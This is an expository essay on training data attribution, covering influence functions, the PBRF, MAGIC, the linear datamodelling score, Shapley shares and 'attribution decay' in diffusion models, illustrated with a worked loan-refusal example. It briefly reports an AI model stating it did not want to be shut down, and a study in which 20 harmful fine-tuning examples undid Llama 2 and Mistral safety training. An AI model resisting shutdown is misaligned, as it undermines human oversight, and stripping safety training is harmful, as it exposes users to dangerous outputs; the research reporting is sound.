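In the loan example, the formula is simple enough to check against the true answer. The model has one parameter, θ, which is the score itself. Each borrower has a value y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and the loss is the squared difference, (θ − y)². The score that minimises the average loss is the mean of the ten y values, 0.6.

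For one of the defaulters, the gradient of the loss is 2 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.8. The Hessian is 2, and ∇f is 1 because the output is the parameter. The estimated effect of removing the defaulter is therefore (1/10) × 1 × (1/2) × (−0.8) = −0.04, which predicts a score of 0.56. The true score is 5/9, about 0.556. The exact solution is θ(ε) = (0.6 − ε)/(1 − ε), whose slope changes from −0.4 to about −0.49 as the record is removed. The estimate is slightly off because the influence function uses the starting slope throughout.

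For each of the four borrowers who repaid, the same calculation gives an effect of +0.06 (the true figure is about 0.067). Each of these borrowers affects the score more than any defaulter does, because a score of 0.6 fits them worst. If the lender sorted its ten records by the size of their influence, these four would come first, even though their histories are evidence against refusing her.

Removing one defaulter lowers the score to 0.556, but the lender still refuses the applicant because its threshold is 0.5. Removing a borrower who repaid raises the score. Removing any one of the ten records changes the score but not the decision, so no record has a leave-one-out effect on the decision, although removing two defaulters together would reverse it. An influence function can't measure an effect on the decision either, because it needs a slope, and a yes-or-no decision stays the same as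 the score changes until it flips at the threshold. Attribution methods therefore trace a score or a loss, and someone has to work out separately whether the change would have altered the decision.

Removing a record can also be the wrong test. Suppose one of the six defaulters actually repaid and a clerk recorded a default by mistake. Deleting the record leaves the refusal in place, but correcting it gives five defaulters out of ten and a score of 0.5, so the applicant gets her loan. Koh and Liang extend their formula to changed examples by replacing the old gradient with the new one. Here the gradient goes from −0.8 to 1.2, and the formula correctly predicts that the score falls by exactly 0.1. An applicant who saw only the leave-one-out effect would wrongly conclude that the clerk's mistake did not affect her refusal.

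### How neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the parameters have a single best setting, that training has reached it, and that removing the example is a small change. The loan model meets the first two conditions perfectly and the third fairly well. Neural networks usually meet only the third, because one example in millions carries very little weight.

A network often has more parameters than training examples, so many different settings fit the data equally well. Retraining from a new random start can therefore lead to a different setting even if nobody has removed any training examples. Developers also tend to stop training early, to save computing time or to prevent the model from fitting quirks of the training data. The gradient is then not zero, so the equation behind the derivation is false. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that, as a result, the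 Hessian may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and the original formula is undefined.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) corrects the common claim that the loss must have only one minimum. If training has settled at one of many minima, the formula describes how that minimum would shift. The simple derivation still fails when the minimum is a flat region, because then no single point is the lowest.

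Researchers get around these problems by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, which never has negative curvature for the usual loss functions. They also add a small positive number λ to its diagonal so that it has an inverse. This addition, called damping, changes the attribution scores. In the loan example, a λ of 2 would double the curvature and halve the estimated effect, so the predicted score would be 0.58 instead of 0.56, even though the applicant's records were the same.

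### The question that the usual estimates answer

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examine why influence estimates for neural networks often disagree with actual retraining. They divide the disagreement into five parts. Two are approximation errors, which come from treating a curve as a straight line and from computing the inverse only roughly. The other three arise because the formula describes something other than retraining. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula starts from the finished model. The formula also includes damping, which keeps the parameters close to their current values. Finally, if the developer stopped training early, the retrained model may keep improving on all the other examples for reasons unrelated to the missing one.

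In the neural networks they tested, these three differences were far larger than the two errors. Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula is a good approximation to something else, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To compute it, one starts from the finished model, with parameters θₛ, and looks for new parameters that minimise:

(average change in predictions) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

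The middle term pushes the model to do worse on example z. The first term penalises any change in its predictions on the training data, measured by the Bregman divergence, which for squared loss is the squared difference between the old and new predictions. The last term penalises moving the parameters. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if someone made it partly forget one example while changing as little else as possible.

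The experiments support this reading. Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network to recognise handwritten digits, deleted random training examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with the measured changes in test loss. The estimates' correlation with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the networks, while their correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Agreement on ranking was less consistent, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for one network, which matters to users who look only at the top of a ranked list. The estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression, a simpler kind of model that satisfies the assumptions.

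Later work has kept this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it and applies the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a way to avoid unrealistic assumptions.

Bae and colleagues see their result as largely good news. A developer looking for mislabelled data can use the PBRF just as well as retraining, and may even prefer it, because retraining mixes the effect of a missing example with the effect of extra training. The result is less useful to the applicant, who wants to know what would have happened if the lender had never had a certain record. The PBRF describes how the lender's existing model would respond to a small adjustment. The output depends on the record in that limited sense, but a high score does not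 establish that the output would have been different without it.

### This model or the average model

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can mean two things, because training involves chance. It usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes how this particular model would have differed without the example from how models trained this way would differ on average without it, two questions that earlier work tended to conflate.

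Suppose the lender replaces its lookup with a neural network and trains it ten times on the same records. Eight of the resulting models give the applicant a score of 0.45 and two give her 0.55. The average is 0.47, which would have got her the loan, but the lender happens to be using one of the other two and refuses her. No training record explains why she got 0.55 and not 0.45, since all ten models learned from the same records. Ilyas and Engstrom make the point with a formula. The expected squared error of any attribution method that predicts the output of a new training run is the sum of two terms:

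(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

A better method can shrink the first term but cannot change the second, because that part of the output does not come from the choice of data.

To measure how one example affected this particular model, the developer repeats the training with the same starting parameters and the same order of examples, but sets that example's weight to zero. With these random elements fixed, the data weights completely determine the output, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, estimates the result of this retraining by differentiating through the whole training run. Averaging the results over many different random starts gives the example's effect on the average model.

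Mlodozeniec and colleagues go further and try to explain the whole range of possible models. Their framework, distributional attribution, treats each training run as a draw from a probability distribution. An example is influential if removing it changes the distribution's mean, variance, or overall shape. They measure changes in shape with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other.

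Mlodozeniec and colleagues demonstrate the difference between a training example's influence on the average prediction and its influence on how much predictions vary between runs by fitting curves to a small set of points. Removing one point, x₃₀, shifts the average prediction at a chosen test location more than removing any other. Removing another, x₃₁, has only a modest effect on the average, but the predictions of different runs spread out sharply. An attribution method that measured only averages would rank x₃₁ well below x₃₀, although x₃₁ keeps the predictions of different runs close together. On real data, they ranked random groups of training examples by their effect on the mean and by their effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only 8% for a dataset on the strength of concrete and 11% for handwritten digits.

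This work also offers another way to interpret the results of Bae and colleagues. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution very little, so comparing one model trained with it and one trained without it mostly measures chance. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% when Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over hundreds of runs. They also prove that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run under certain conditions, including that training settles at a local minimum. This connects the formula to retraining. When developers stop training well before it reaches a minimum, the objection that the formula describes something other than retraining still seems to apply.

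An applicant who contests a single decision normally wants to know whether the particular model that refused her would still have done so if the disputed record had been missing or correct. The behaviour of the average model cannot answer this question, though it is useful to an auditor judging the lender's method. With the lender's original lookup, there is no difference between the two, because the same files always give the same score.

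The applicant could have a different complaint if eight out of ten models trained on the same data would have approved her. She could object that the refusal came down to a random starting point, which is not a reason to refuse anyone. She would not learn this from a list of influential records, even an accurate one.

### Resemblance and shares of credit

Some methods called attribution don't estimate what would happen without a given training example. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, an overview by the developers of the quanda software library, lists several other approaches, including adding up each example's contributions during training and finding examples that the model treats as similar to the test case.

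A training example's influence on a prediction can differ a great deal from its resemblance to the test example. Koh and Liang trained two image classifiers to tell dogs from fish and examined a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. For the simpler classifier, influence fell as the pixels of a training image became less like those of the test image, but for the classifier built on a neural network, some of the most helpful training images were of dogs. In another experiment, on handwritten 1s and 7s, many training images of a 7 made the model less confident that a new 7 was a 7.

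The same can happen with text. A passage that repeats a chatbot's answer word for word may have almost no influence on that answer if the model saw the fact so often elsewhere that its loss on the passage is close to zero. A search for matching text would still find the passage.

TracIn, a 2020 method that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, tracks how the loss on a test case changes during training. If the model trains on one example at a time, TracIn credits the change at each step to the example used in that step. The credits add up to the total change in the loss over training. But an example can receive credit for teaching the model something it would otherwise have learned from a later example, so a large credit does not imply a large leave-one-out effect.

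Shapley values also divide up a total. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in game theory in the 1950s as a fair way to share the proceeds of a joint effort, and Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied them to training data in 2019. The leave-one-out effect compares the full dataset with the dataset minus one example. An example's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when the example is added to each possible subset of the other examples.

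Ten loan records are few enough to calculate the Shapley shares exactly. If the score is 0 when the lender has no records, each of the six defaulters gets a share of about +0.186 and each of the four borrowers who repaid gets about −0.129, which add up to the applicant's score of 0.6. The ten leave-one-out effects add up to zero, so nobody could use them to divide the score. But the Shapley shares depend on the score with no records. If that score is 0.5 instead, the shares become about +0.136 and −0.179, and each borrower who repaid counts for more than each defaulter.

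Such shares make sense for dividing royalties among the people whose work went into a model. They are less suited to an applicant's complaint, because they average over hypothetical lenders with one, three or seven records, and the applicant dealt with a lender that had ten.

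## How accurate attribution is for large models

A researcher can check a list of influential training examples in two ways. One is to retrain the model without some of the examples and see whether the output changes as the scores predicted. The other is to read the top-ranked examples and see whether they have the property the output depends on, such as stating the same fact that a chatbot gave.

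An attribution method can pass a retraining test but fail when a researcher reads its list of top-ranked examples, or the reverse, because the passages that influence an output need not be the ones that support it. Retraining is the more direct check, since attribution is supposed to estimate its effects, but it takes a lot of compute. Reading the list is easier, but the researcher needs an independent way of knowing which examples should rank highest.

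### The linear datamodelling score

Removing one example from a large training set usually changes an output too little to measure reliably, so researchers remove many at once. The most common measure is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom calculate it as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of it, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for one test case, usually the loss.
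3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the missing examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

Researchers then average the result over many test cases. A score of 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and guessing would score about 0.

The lender's ten records show what a perfect score does and does not guarantee. Suppose the lender fits the applicant's score to ten fixed records and then removes two of them. The influence function gives each defaulter an effect of −0.04 and each borrower who repaid an effect of +0.06, so the predictions are:

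| Records removed | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Two defaulters | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| One defaulter and one borrower who repaid | 0.62 | 0.625 |
| Two borrowers who repaid | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The order is right, so the LDS is 1. But the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. Without the two defaulters, the applicant would have got her loan, but the influence function predicts that the lender would still have refused her. Someone contesting a decision needs to know the size of the effect as well as the order, at least when the score is close to the threshold.

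### From small networks to language models

When Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks, they tested the estimates on a network with only 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi tested a wider range of networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) and found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep ones. Their smallest networks, which classified irises from a few measurements, were small enough for the Hessian to be calculated exactly. For one of these networks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 when training included a penalty on large parameters and about 0.51 when it did not. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

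On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that even the results of retraining were noisy, which left them without a reliable standard for judging the estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later re-examined these experiments and the procedures researchers use for validation, because the reason for the fragility was still unclear. Part of the reason is probably, as Bae and colleagues said, that the usual formula describes a small adjustment to the finished model and not a new training run.

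Before 2023, researchers had estimated influence only in models with up to 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* raised this to 52 billion by using EK-FAC, an approximation to the Hessian that takes less compute. The researchers compared their estimates with the small-adjustment quantity (the PBRF) but did not test whether the PBRF matched retraining. They could search only part of the training data, so they probably missed some passages with more influence than those they found.

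The content of the top passages made the study persuasive. In one test, an AI assistant had said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages only shared words with this answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's lonely computer pleads with the crew to stay. This scene may plausibly have influenced the answer, but nobody retrained the model without it to check.

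A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported mostly negative results in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned two open language models of about seven billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful examples, in which the model complies with a dangerous request, into harmless ones. This was enough to undo the models' safety training. They then tested whether influence scores could trace a harmful answer back to the harmful examples. The scores usually did when these examples made up half of the data. When they made up 8%, accuracy fell to 7.3% at best for Llama 2 and 21.2% for Mistral. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal activity on the harmful answer and on each training example, was at least 96% accurate.

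Li and colleagues suggest three causes: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the possibility that parameters change without a matching change in behaviour. However, their tests assume that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the output. This is reasonable for the harmful examples, since fine-tuning on harmless data alone left the safety training intact. The assumption is less clearly reasonable in another test, where the model labels the emotion in a sentence and any training sentence with the same emotion counts as a correct answer. A method that looks for similar examples will do well if it is scored on finding them. The results are a serious warning about influence scores, but they don't show that the similarity method would predict the effect of retraining any better.

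### Differentiating through a training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, treats the entire training run as one calculation that takes the training examples' weights as inputs and produces the model's output. It then differentiates this calculation with respect to each training example's weight, instead of relying on the Hessian of the finished model.

Write sₜ for the state of training at step t, which includes the model's parameters. Each step produces the next state from the current one and the weighted examples in that step's batch. By the chain rule, the effect of an example's weight w on the output f is a sum over all the steps:

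df/dw = Σₜ (effect of sₜ₊₁ on f) × (direct effect of w on sₜ₊₁)

The program starts with the effect of the final state on the output, uses it to calculate the effect of the state before, and repeats this back to the start of training. Along the way, it adds up what each example contributed at each step.

A tiny version of the lender's model starts with a score of 0 and trains on two records, one after the other. Each record moves the score halfway towards its value, or proportionally less if the lender gives the record a lower weight. The first record is a default, with the value 1, and moves the score from 0 to 0.5. The second is a repayment, with the value 0, and moves the score to 0.25.

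Going backwards, the repayment lowered the final score by 0.25. The last step halved whatever score it started from, so only 0.25 of the 0.5 added by the default remained in the final score. Retraining confirms both effects, since the final score would be 0 without the default and 0.5 without the repayment. But if the lender removes both records, the score stays at 0. Adding the two effects predicts 0.25, which is wrong because the repayment lowers the score only if the default has raised it first.

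MAGIC's predictions for groups of examples are sums like this one. They are very accurate when a small part of the data is missing and less accurate when a large part is.

To work backwards, the program needs the state of training at every step, in reverse order. The most direct approach, storing every state, would need terabytes even for a network that recognises handwritten digits, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). The paper's algorithm, REPLAY, saves only a few states and recovers the others by rerunning parts of the training. For 10,000 steps, it might keep about 40 states at a time and run the equivalent of five training runs. Every rerun must use the same random numbers and the same order of examples as the original training.

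Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. When a random 1% of these images were left out, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters, to follow instructions. MAGIC scored 0.97 on this model, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions of the loss were also about the right size, while those of the earlier methods were so far off that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same chart. For the applicant close to the lender's threshold, the size of the predictions may matter as much as the correlation.

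The comparison favours MAGIC to some extent because the retrained models kept the same random start and order of examples, as MAGIC assumes, while some of the earlier methods aim to predict the average model. But the test suits an applicant who asks about the particular model that refused her.

A more serious limitation is that the training has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not abruptly alter its effect. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often violate this condition and produce infinite or useless derivatives. Developers can usually find a smoother variant, although this may take some work. They can also train the model for a few hundred steps first and attribute only what happens afterwards, but this leaves out the earliest data. Neither option helps much when an auditor has to investigate a model that a company has already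 trained another way.

### Many outputs at once

MAGIC must run a separate replay for each output, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For the small image classifier, each replay took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as much compute as training, so MAGIC needed less to explain a single output. But unlike MAGIC, the earlier methods can reuse most of their work for the next output, so a lender explaining thousands of decisions would need far more compute with MAGIC.

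Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by estimating the scores for many outputs together. The scores form a table with one row for each output and one column for each training example, and MAGIC fills in one row per replay. A replay can just as easily measure a weighted sum of rows, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. So they measure a few well-chosen sums and estimate each row as the combination of those sums that comes closest to it. Finding these combinations takes one extra forward pass through training for every replay.

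The mixtures can be chosen with MAGE, which minimises the total error in the table, or SPELL, which gives every output equal weight and is meant for predicting the effects of retraining. The table below gives the LDS for 500 outputs after removing 1% of the data. The image classifier had 10 million parameters and the language model 92 million. The language model's attributions cover only its fine-tuning, which used 2,048 passages from simple stories.

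| Method | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, 50 replays | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| SPELL, 100 replays | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC, 500 replays | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat the other low-compute methods in these tests, but with a fifth of the replays it reached only about half of MAGIC's score. With 100 replays, MAGE reproduced the image classifier's table with a relative error of 0.16, yet its LDS was only 0.34. The total error mostly reflects the outputs for which training examples have large effects, so a table can be accurate overall and still be poor for many individual outputs. If a lender reports only the overall accuracy of its attribution system, it hasn't shown that the scores for any particular applicant are reliable.

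### Longer runs and larger removals

Training a language model from scratch takes many more steps than fine-tuning, and small errors can build up along the way. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC under these conditions in *MathaMAGICal*. They trained models on equal parts web text and artificial arithmetic problems, then checked whether the models could add and then multiply, an order of operations absent from the training data.

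When MAGIC was applied to all 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the numbers during the backward pass fixed the overflow, but accuracy remained low. The LDS was 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, which could easily have been chance because only 12 models were retrained for each. A setting that made the training steps gentler was no solution either, because it prevented the model from learning any of the arithmetic.

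MAGIC did work over short stretches of training. Starting from saved checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues attributed the next 100 steps and obtained an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when they extended the window to 400 steps, although they also changed the number of examples per step. This fits with *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which examined related methods and identified the learning rate and the number of steps as the two factors behind one main type of error.

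A 100-step window also leaves out everything the model learned earlier. The rankings of individual passages held for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the optimiser or the batch size, the new ranking of the same passages had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Broad patterns were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples and simple sums were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. Deleting all the worked examples stopped the model from learning the task, while deleting the same amount of random data left it solving 148 of 200 problems. A developer can therefore use such experiments to learn which type of data a skill depends on, even if single passages would be ranked differently in the next run.

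The LDS also depends on removing data at random. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, points out that random removals may poorly predict what happens when many closely related examples are removed, such as all of one artist's work. Adding up the effects of individual examples leaves out the interactions between them, and more computing power does not fix this. Gunn writes that no existing method can be made as accurate as desired for real AI training, and proposes one that could be in principle.

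Gunn's method keeps the interactions between examples. In the two-record example, the interaction is an extra −0.25 that applies only when the lender removes both records, and including it makes the prediction exactly right. A large model has far too many pairs of examples to store a number for each, so the method records how the training run responds to random combinations of weights and estimates the interactions from those responses. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. The proof assumes that interactions quickly become negligible as the groups of examples get larger. Gunn has checked this assumption only in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model, so it is not yet known whether it holds for large models.

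### What the top-ranked passages contain

Most people who use attribution will read the top-ranked passages and never retrain a model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to establish that an output depends on a particular property of the training passages, and tested whether the top-ranked passages have that property.

The researchers chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and removed every sentence that contained it from the training text. Then they trained one model on the full text and another on the reduced text. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence to an incorrect one, they concluded that it had learned the property from the removed sentences. Finally, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed. They repeated this with training texts of 68 million to 5.6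 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using models built like GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

The three attribution methods differ in how they treat curvature. GradSim ignores it and compares gradients directly. TrackStar, developed by Chang and colleagues, estimates it from the gradients. K-FAC approximates the Hessian layer by layer. To focus on the property itself, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

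K-FAC was the best attribution method on all four grammatical constructions, but its accuracy varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of its top ten contained the same construction. Its best figure was 51% both for words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative and for a rule about the word order of questions, and 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found the reflexives perfectly and matched K-FAC on questions, but did worse on the other two.

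For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences named both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. These figures are far above chance, because each search covered about five million sentences, but most of the sentences a user would see do not connect the two things. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 19% of the top sentences named both and 66% named only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23", which Sindlinger and colleagues blame on a step in the calculation that gives very short sentences too much weight.

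BM25 did worse than attribution on facts, but the comparison was unfair to it because the ranking used only the difference between a correct and an incorrect sentence. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searched for "France" alone. It improved substantially when it could search for the whole correct sentence, as a user normally would.

The 35% measures how often the top sentences look like evidence, and only indirectly how often the attribution scores are right. A model might learn that Paris is in France partly from the many sentences that mention only one of them. For less common names, Sindlinger and colleagues had removed those sentences too, so part of what they counted as a miss may have helped the model learn the fact. Removing the data also had a surprisingly small effect, lowering accuracy on facts with enough support in the training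 text by less than four percentage points. For the larger text, only 52 facts clearly depended on the removed sentences.

Retraining without the top-ranked passages would help to settle this. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test for grammar in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by their influence on each of 15 grammatical phenomena, then set aside those that contained the phenomenon itself. They retrained the model without the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text. For comparison, they also retrained it without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. In total they trained 270 models of 67 million parameters each, with different groups of sentences removed.

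Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every phenomenon and in all five starting models. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen for a different phenomenon usually made almost no difference. One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a reflexive that agrees with its subject but lacks the relative clause that would have made it a direct example of the rule in question.

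So training sentences can affect an output without containing what a reader would look for. Direct examples never made up more than about a third of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon. But Dai and colleagues tested sentences in groups of 60,000, so we can infer little about any one sentence, and they note that their result does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest drops also tended to occur where the models had barely learned the rule. Nobody has yet done the same experiment for facts, which would show whether those sentences about Paris alone contribute.

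A study of toxic language had less success with whole documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zachary Coalson and colleagues ranked the training documents of a 160-million-parameter model by their influence on toxic outputs. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. The scores did not separate toxic passages from ordinary words that toxic and harmless texts share, or from isolated odd words in harmless documents. When Coalson and colleagues scored individual words in context and suppressed the worst ones during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

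Matlin and colleagues conclude that a pattern that makes sense to a reader may not be what the model depended on. When an offensive document topped a list in this study, its offensive content was often not the reason, though a user would naturally assume it was.

### The pretraining of frontier models

There is now good evidence that attribution can predict the effect of removing a small random part of the fine-tuning data, at least for models of up to two billion parameters with a suitably smooth training routine. For pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, comparable accuracy has so far been limited to short stretches of training in small models. Influence rankings can also identify large groups of sentences that matter for grammar. None of these experiments pretrained a frontier model, and the largest model they pretrained, in the toxicity study, had one billion parameters.

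It is hard to say whether the results carry over. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that training data tends to affect small and large models in similar ways. But the passages behind the shutdown answer were completely different for the models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it predict existing text. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* leaves open whether its findings apply to this kind of training.

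Testing attribution directly on a frontier model would be extremely expensive. A single replay costs several times as much as the original training, and an LDS also requires many retrained models. Only the developer could attempt it, because outsiders lack the training data and the exact record of the training run. A high attribution score for such a model therefore remains an estimate that nobody has checked against retraining.

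The applicant may be in a better position, because credit models are usually tiny by comparison and a lender can often retrain one in minutes. If she disputes a record, the lender can correct or remove it, retrain the model with everything else unchanged, and tell her whether she would still have been refused the loan.

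## When no single training example makes the difference

Retraining without a disputed record can still mislead the applicant. If the lender fits her score to only ten training records, it might refuse her even after removing any one of them. Each record would then seem irrelevant when tested alone, even though the refusal was based entirely on those ten.

Large image generators may often produce images that don't depend on any single training example. Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT published "Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable" in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They describe "attribution decay", in which each training item matters less to a given output as the model learns from more data. They think it often makes no sense to attribute a generated image to any one training item.

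### Measuring attribution decay

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a neural network predicts which part of the current picture is noise. To learn what the model would have produced without a certain training image, a researcher would normally have to retrain it without that image and start again from the same noise. Doing this for every image in a large collection would take too much computation.

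Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by building an ensemble of smaller diffusion models and averaging their noise predictions. Each member is trained on about half of the data. To remove a training image, Dai and Gifford switch off every member trained on it and generate the picture again with the others.

This works only if switching off those members does not remove other images too. Suppose there are four members and six training images, and each image goes to a different pair of members. If the first image went to members 1 and 2, removing it means switching those off, which leaves members 3 and 4. Every other image went to at least one of the remaining two, so only the first image disappears completely. The number of combinations grows quickly with more members. If each image goes to 11 of 22 members, there are enough combinations for 705,432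 images.

The removal is exact because the remaining members never saw the training image. But it works only for models built this way, not for an ordinary image generator that has already been trained. Switching off half of the ensemble also disturbs the model much more than losing one image would. This makes the result more convincing if the generated picture hardly changes, but a large change may come partly from the missing members.

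For each generated image, Dai and Gifford compare the original with every version that lacks one item. The largest difference they find is the counterfactual radius:

radius of x = the largest distance between x and any version of x with one item removed

A radius of zero means that no single removal changed anything. This was rare in the 2024 experiments, happening for 14 of 3,731 images from a model that drew handwritten digits in pure black and white. The 2024 paper suggests calling a colour image nearly unattributable when its radius is below some threshold, ideally one too small for people to notice the difference.

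MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes the larger study behind the *Nature Communications* paper. Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the training sets grew, following an inverse power law, so every tenfold increase in the data divided the radius by the same factor. The pattern held whether they compared images pixel by pixel or by meaning. It also held for models that follow text prompts, and when they kept the removed share of the data constant.

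Averaging over many ensemble members could dilute the effect of a single image. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models, and the decay appeared there too. According to Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, a commentary for the image-licensing industry, these models learned from small sets of handwritten digits. The check therefore supports the method, but it did not cover the large datasets where a single image matters least. Commercial generators learn from around a billion images, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

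The study covers only diffusion models, and MIT describes the question as open for large language models. According to Kaptur, Dai and Gifford suspect that the features behind an output recur throughout the training data, so a model that loses one item can still learn them from many others. This explanation would also apply to text. It fits the results of Sindlinger and colleagues, whose language models lost little accuracy on facts even when every sentence stating those facts was removed from the training data. But nobody has measured a counterfactual radius for a large language model.

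The word "often" in the paper's title also matters. Kaptur describes an image that changed substantially when all of the painter Robert Campin's work was removed from the model's 1,336 training artworks. Gordon (2026), in *When AI art has no author*, the MIT News version of the same account, shows a portrait that looks almost the same whichever of 744 artists is removed. The two models appear to have learned from the same collection. The headline of Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, which calls such proof impossible, is therefore too strong.

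### Not needed, but used

Dai's reasoning, as MIT quotes it, amounts to a short argument:

1. If removing a training example leaves an output unchanged, the example did not affect the output.
2. For some outputs, this is true of every training example.

Therefore, no training example affected these outputs, and it makes no sense to attribute them to any one example.

The experiments support premise 2, at least if "unchanged" means that nobody would notice a difference. Premise 1 is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, which says that one thing caused another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails in cases of overdetermination, where more than one cause, or more than one combination of causes, would have been enough. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a forest in which an arsonist drops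 a match just as lightning strikes. Either would have burned the forest down without the other, so premise 1 implies that neither affected the fire.

The loan example provides an even simpler counterexample. Suppose the lender looks up the ten closest borrowers, as it originally did, and the eleventh-closest also defaulted. If the lender deletes one of the six defaulters, the eleventh borrower moves into the ten, and the score stays at 0.6. By premise 1, the deleted record did not affect the score. Yet the lender's files show that it was one of the ten records used to calculate the score, and that the eleventh was not. Dai and Gifford are right that an unchanged image demonstrates that the model did not need the missing item, but the model may still have used it.

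The study concludes that the output depends on no single example, but the output could still depend entirely on all of them together. Dai accepts this, saying in an interview with Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that without any of the artworks there would be no model. The 2024 paper lists as a limitation that it never removes several sources at once. The study therefore doesn't show that generated images owe nothing to the training data.

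### Removing two records

If the lender deletes two defaulters from the ten fixed records, the score rises to 4/8 and the applicant gets her loan. There are 15 such pairs, and deleting any one of them would have reversed the decision.

Adding up influence scores, as before, wrongly predicts a refusal. It is tempting to blame the approximation, but the exact leave-one-out effects also give the wrong decision:

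| Method | Score without two defaulters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two influence scores | 0.52 | Refuse |
| Adding two exact leave-one-out effects | 0.511 | Refuse |
| Deleting both records | 0.50 | Lend |

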